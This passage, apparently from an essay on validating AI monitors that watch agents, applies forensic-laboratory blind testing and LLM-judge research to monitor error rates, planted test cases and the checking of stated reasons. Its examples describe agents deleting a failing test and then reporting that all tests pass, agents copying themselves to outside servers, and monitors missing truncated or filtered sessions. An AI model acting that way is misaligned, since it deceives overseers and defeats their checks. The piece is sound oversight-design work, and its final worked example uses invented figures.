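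Researchers who use AI models to grade other models' answers have proposed similar rules. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of cases, measuring both of the judge's error rates on that sample, and reporting the final figure with a confidence interval. Existing evaluations typically give one number without an interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that researchers should not assume a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. A monitor tested on one company's agent may likewise miss more when it reads another's.

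*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest reporting scheme. Its five cards contain 45 questions about an AI judge, covering the context, the criteria, early trials, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. A developer has to state the exact model version and prompt, whether the test included hard cases, and what harm a wrong result could do. The cards would make monitors much easier to compare, but they set no pass marks, so a developer could answer every question honestly about a monitor that is wrong half the time.

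A monitor can also score well on known cases without detecting misconduct. If the bad transcripts in a test are all longer than the harmless ones, a monitor that reacts to length will get a high score. A test or judge has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked five public sets of labels used to validate AI judges and found that a program reading only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels. In one set, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

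Chen and colleagues propose testing a judge with two kinds of small edit. The first kind, such as a change of formatting, should not affect the verdict, and *S* is the share of these edits that leave it unchanged. The second kind should change the verdict, and *R* is the share of these that do. Both need to be high, because a judge that gives every item the same verdict has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0.

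They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. With the judges' cut-offs set so that *S* was at least 0.90, *S* was 0.945 and *R* only 0.319, meaning the judges were very stable but missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. The judges assessed single claims, so the figures don't carry over to agents' transcripts, but the same kind of test can be used on them. A tester could rename the files in the story of the deleted test, which should not change the score, and then add an instruction authorising the deletion, which should lower it.

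Most of the work in this testing is establishing the right answers. Mohl and colleagues' estimate implies that roughly 5,000 transcripts are needed at a 2% base rate, and reading them at 15 minutes each takes 1,250 hours. Other testers can avoid some of this work by using METR's public collection. Hall and Thompson compared several developers' models on that collection and reported which ones refused, which comes close to meeting this part of the standard, but they covered only reward hacking and sandbagging.

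### Blind test cases in the daily stream

Good results on an announced test may not hold in ordinary work. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a US Centers for Disease Control study of medical laboratories. Most had perfect scores on tests they knew about, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the researchers disguised the tests as ordinary samples. They had been giving the announced samples to their most experienced staff or analysing them repeatedly. Similarly, a monitor's developer may test it with cleaner logs or a longer time limit than it has in live use.

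A blind test case is an item with a known answer that testers place among ordinary work so that the judge cannot tell it is a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory independent of the police, has used them since 2015. It began with four blood samples, and by the end of 2018 its analysts had completed about 900 test cases. It aims for test cases to make up 5% of the caseload in each discipline. According to the center's board papers, *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), staff submitted 350 in 2024.

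The analysts know about the programme but not which cases are fake, and convincing fakes are hard to make. Toxicologists noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat, so the staff who make the fakes started writing with their other hand. A fingerprint analyst recognised another because "no one holds a crowbar like this". The director pays $10 in coffee vouchers to anyone who correctly identifies a fake and collects a dollar for a wrong guess, which gets analysts to explain how they could tell. A developer could similarly ask the monitor to pick out the planted transcripts, and rebuild them if the monitor does better than chance.

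A record with no errors can be weak evidence of accuracy if many of the answers were inconclusive. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) reported on 51 fake cases in Houston in which examiners made no false matches or false exclusions. The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer if the evidence justifies it, and examiners gave that answer for 31% of the same-gun comparisons and 74% of the 143 different-gun ones. With no errors in the remaining 37 different-gun comparisons, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 8%, and even that assumes comparisons from the same case are independent. Neuman and colleagues point out that the laboratory deliberately chose difficult evidence, so examiners may be inconclusive less often in real cases.

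CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) summarises results for 376 fingerprints in 144 fake cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they found no match for 41% of the prints even though the right person was in the police database. The main problem was outside their control, because the database search listed the right person among its top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time. When the search did return the right candidate, examiners wrongly rejected it only twice.

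Many monitors also use a scan that takes little compute to filter sessions before the language model reads them. Testers who give transcripts directly to the model will not notice when the scan discards a session it should have passed on. Planted test sessions should therefore enter where real ones do. Some should be harmless look-alikes, such as authorised deletions, and someone outside the monitoring team should keep the list of right answers, though that person can also be wrong. A Houston analyst once reported methamphetamine in a test sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. Further testing showed that the analyst was right, and the staff who made the sample had probably contaminated it.

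Planted cases show only whether the monitor catches the kinds of misconduct that testers thought to plant, so people also need to read a random sample of the sessions it passed. Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) requires a similar review of a sample of finished work. For a monitor, the sample has to be large. Suppose it reviews 10,000 sessions, correctly flags 180 bad ones and passes 9,624. If people read 300 of the passed sessions and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of all those it passed, or about 96, could still be bad. The monitor's detection rate could then be as low as 65%. A clean sample of 3,000 would put the rate at 95% or better, but reading it would take 750 hours at 15 minutes per session. Developers can save time by sampling more heavily from high-stakes sessions and those that scored just below the cut-off, provided they correct for this when estimating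 the overall rate.

Houston ran its programme without a substantial budget increase, although it already had a separate quality division and needed help from the police and the county sheriff. OpenAI does something similar by planting tests in its internal coding traffic.

### Testing the reasons separately

The easiest way to test a stated reason is to check whether the evidence it cites exists. A program can confirm that a quotation appears at the cited step, and a person can then judge whether it supports the accusation. Developers can run the program on every flag.

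Testing whether the cited fact mattered to the verdict takes more work. The tester removes the deletion from the monitor's input, repairs anything that refers to it and reruns the monitor several times, then repeats this with an uncited action of similar size. If removing the deletion changes the verdict far more often than removing the other action does, the deletion probably influenced the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the monitor may have had a second ground for the flag, so the tester has to remove the suspected grounds together.

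In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) automated a related check for AI judges that look for harmful requests. In one example, a judge wrongly marked a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. A language model proposed reasons for and against that verdict, and a standard statistical method picked out the words that had most influenced the judge. Another model then discarded any reason those words did not support. The resulting explanation was that the request was harmful because of "cutting off heads, distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context".

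Monitors should adopt the "despite" clause. In the deleted-test case, it would have given the overseer a reason to look at the notes file from step 12. The method itself may be harder to transfer to monitoring, because misconduct in a transcript often depends on how distant steps relate to each other rather than on a few words. It also relies on two more language models, either of which can make mistakes.

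The last test is whether reviewers decide better with the reason than without it. When Gajcin and colleagues showed people summaries of a judge's overall policy, understanding and satisfaction rose only marginally, and neither measures whether people make better decisions. The DeepMind fact-checking experiment is a better template. A developer would randomly give reviewers the verdict alone, the verdict with the cited lines, or the verdict with the full written reason, and count correct decisions separately for true and false flags. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of false flags that reviewers accept takes about 390 decisions on false flags in each group. At five minutes each, that is roughly 65 hours for two groups, which is small compared with the time needed to label the transcripts.

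A reason can pass some of these tests and fail others. If the facts it cites are real and help reviewers, yet removing them rarely changes the verdict, the developer can keep the reason as a pointer to the evidence but should not present it as the basis for the monitor's verdict.

### Limiting what the monitor may write

A monitor should not claim certainty, because no test can show that it never errs. It can quote a plan from an agent's chain of thought, but it should not say the agent meant to deceive unless testers have measured how well it judges intent. Overseers should see its error rates beside its verdict.

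According to PCAST's *Forensic Science in the Criminal Courts*, a set of slides about its 2016 report, the Justice Department's testimony guidelines forbade forensic examiners from giving empirical evidence about accuracy. PCAST asked the department to withdraw and rewrite the guidelines.

Good testing does not guarantee careful wording. In the firearms study, Houston still defined a match as meaning that the chance of another gun having made the marks was so remote as to be a "practical impossibility". Its own blind tests produced only 37 definite answers on different-gun comparisons, far too few to support that claim.

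The laboratory does check what its staff say in court. Its manual requires a qualified observer to review each analyst's testimony at least once in any year the analyst testifies. A committee that includes a layperson also reads transcripts with the analyst's name removed. In 2025, observers covered 95% of testimonies and spent 256 hours in court. A developer could have people review a sample of its monitor's reports in the same way, at far less expense.

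Giving this job to another AI model would be risky. Chen and colleagues found that all seven judges noticed when a claim had been broadened to cover more situations, but largely missed it when the claim became more emphatic. Such a judge might well miss the difference between "did not mention the deletion" and "deliberately concealed the deletion".

The error rates also need to be specific. A general warning that monitors make mistakes could lead overseers to ignore correct flags, much as mock jurors overreacted to a one-sentence caveat about a fingerprint match. The monitor's record on similar past cases is more useful, and is the kind of information that helped people in Wang's study.

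### When to test again

Houston's manual sensibly requires staff who alter a validated method to check its performance, and to validate it again if the change has affected the original validation. Staff must also confirm that a method validated elsewhere works for its purpose in their own laboratory. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that researchers often skip this step with AI judges, assuming that earlier studies have validated the judges for every task.

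| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model behind the monitor | Errors on all known cases, and the stated reasons |
| The monitor's instructions or cut-off score | Errors on all known cases, and the reasons if their content or format changes |
| The kind of task | Errors on new known cases from that task |
| The agent being monitored | Errors on that agent's transcripts, including staged misconduct |
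| The logs or the first filter | Blind cases sent through the whole system |
| Results on blind cases get worse | Whatever the cause turns out to affect |

Companies may update or withdraw their models without notice, so a monitor can change without its developer's knowledge. Running the monitor on a fixed set of cases every week would reveal many of these changes. The right answers are already known, so people need to check only the verdicts that differ from the previous week's. Developers also need a hidden set of cases that they replace regularly, because adjusting a monitor until it passes familiar cases is weak evidence that it will handle new ones.

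### Objections

There may be too few real cases of rare harms for a useful test. If a developer has only 20 real examples of an agent copying itself to an outside server, a monitor that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14% of such cases. Staged examples help, and Houston's are all staged, but agents that are actually trying to avoid detection may behave differently from agents following instructions. The developer should publish the results for real and staged cases separately and accept the wide bound on the miss rate. For the most serious harms, the developer should also restrict what agents can reach, so that safety does not depend on detection. The developer can still measure false flags, because harmless sessions are plentiful.

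Much of a new monitor's validation can fit between releases, because a developer can run the monitor on thousands of stored cases in a day or so. Tests with reviewers take longer, but the old monitor can keep its role until they are finished, while the new one runs beside it. Houston labels equipment that is still undergoing validation so that nobody uses it on casework, and a developer could similarly mark a new monitor's flags "untested". The time validation takes is a bigger problem when a new agent behaves so differently that neither monitor has relevant results. The developer then has to delay wider use of the agent or have people read more of its sessions.

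The strongest objection to requiring tests first is that an untested monitor is often better than none. If 2% of sessions are bad, a person who reads 376 at random will find about eight bad ones. If the same person instead reads 376 sessions flagged by a monitor whose flags are right only 10% of the time, they will find about 38. So a developer has good reason to use an untested monitor to choose which sessions people read, as long as people also read some at random. The developer should not use it to clear sessions, punish a team or justify removing another safeguard. An untested monitor is worse than none if people stop checking sessions themselves because they have it.

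### The standard applied to one monitor

Suppose the payment company from the first example puts its monitor through these tests. All the results are invented.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 600 known bad sessions | 515 flagged, 25 refused or "unsure", 60 passed |
| 3,000 known harmless sessions | 60 flagged, 90 refused or "unsure", 2,850 passed |
| 100 planted bad sessions | 78 flagged, 22 passed |
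| Cited facts in 200 reasons | All present in the log for 198 reasons |
| Cited action removed from 200 flagged sessions | Verdict changed in 120, compared with 14 when testers removed an uncited action |
| Reviewers' right decisions | 74% with the verdict alone, 82% with the cited lines, 75% with the full written reason |

The monitor missed 10% of the known bad sessions, with an upper bound of about 12%, and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, with an upper bound of about 2.5%. Overall, both rates are within the limits of 15% and 3% that the company set in advance. But the monitor missed 18 of the 40 bad sessions with more than 500 steps (45%), and those 18 made up 30% of its 60 misses. In 10,000 ordinary sessions, of which 2% are bad, people would also have to read about 294 harmless sessions because of refusals and "unsure" answers, on top of 196 false flags.

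The monitor passed 22 of the planted sessions, but the logging system had cut off the end of 11 of them, so the monitor never received the part containing the misconduct. It caught 78 of the other 89 planted sessions, or 88%, close to its result on the known cases. The company repairs the logs and plants another 100 sessions.

The reasons cite actions accurately, but removing the cited action left 80 of the 200 verdicts unchanged. An overseer therefore shouldn't close a case just because the cited action was harmless. Reviewers did best when shown only the cited lines. The full written reason added a paragraph about the agent's motives and led them to accept more false flags, so the company drops that paragraph.

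The company can now use the monitor's flags to decide which sessions people read, and its cited lines to show them where to start. It can't treat a pass as reassurance about a session of more than 500 steps, or cite the monitor as evidence that an agent meant to deceive anyone. In the version of the story where the agent had read an instruction to delete the old tests, the report would say:

> The agent deleted the refund-rounding test at step 47, after the test failed three times. In its closing message, the agent said that all tests pass and did not mention the deletion. The evidence against this verdict is that the agent read a notes file at step 12 with instructions for anyone working on the project to delete leftover refund tests. People have investigated 40 earlier flags for deleted tests and found 22 justified. Nobody has tested how well this monitor judges intent.
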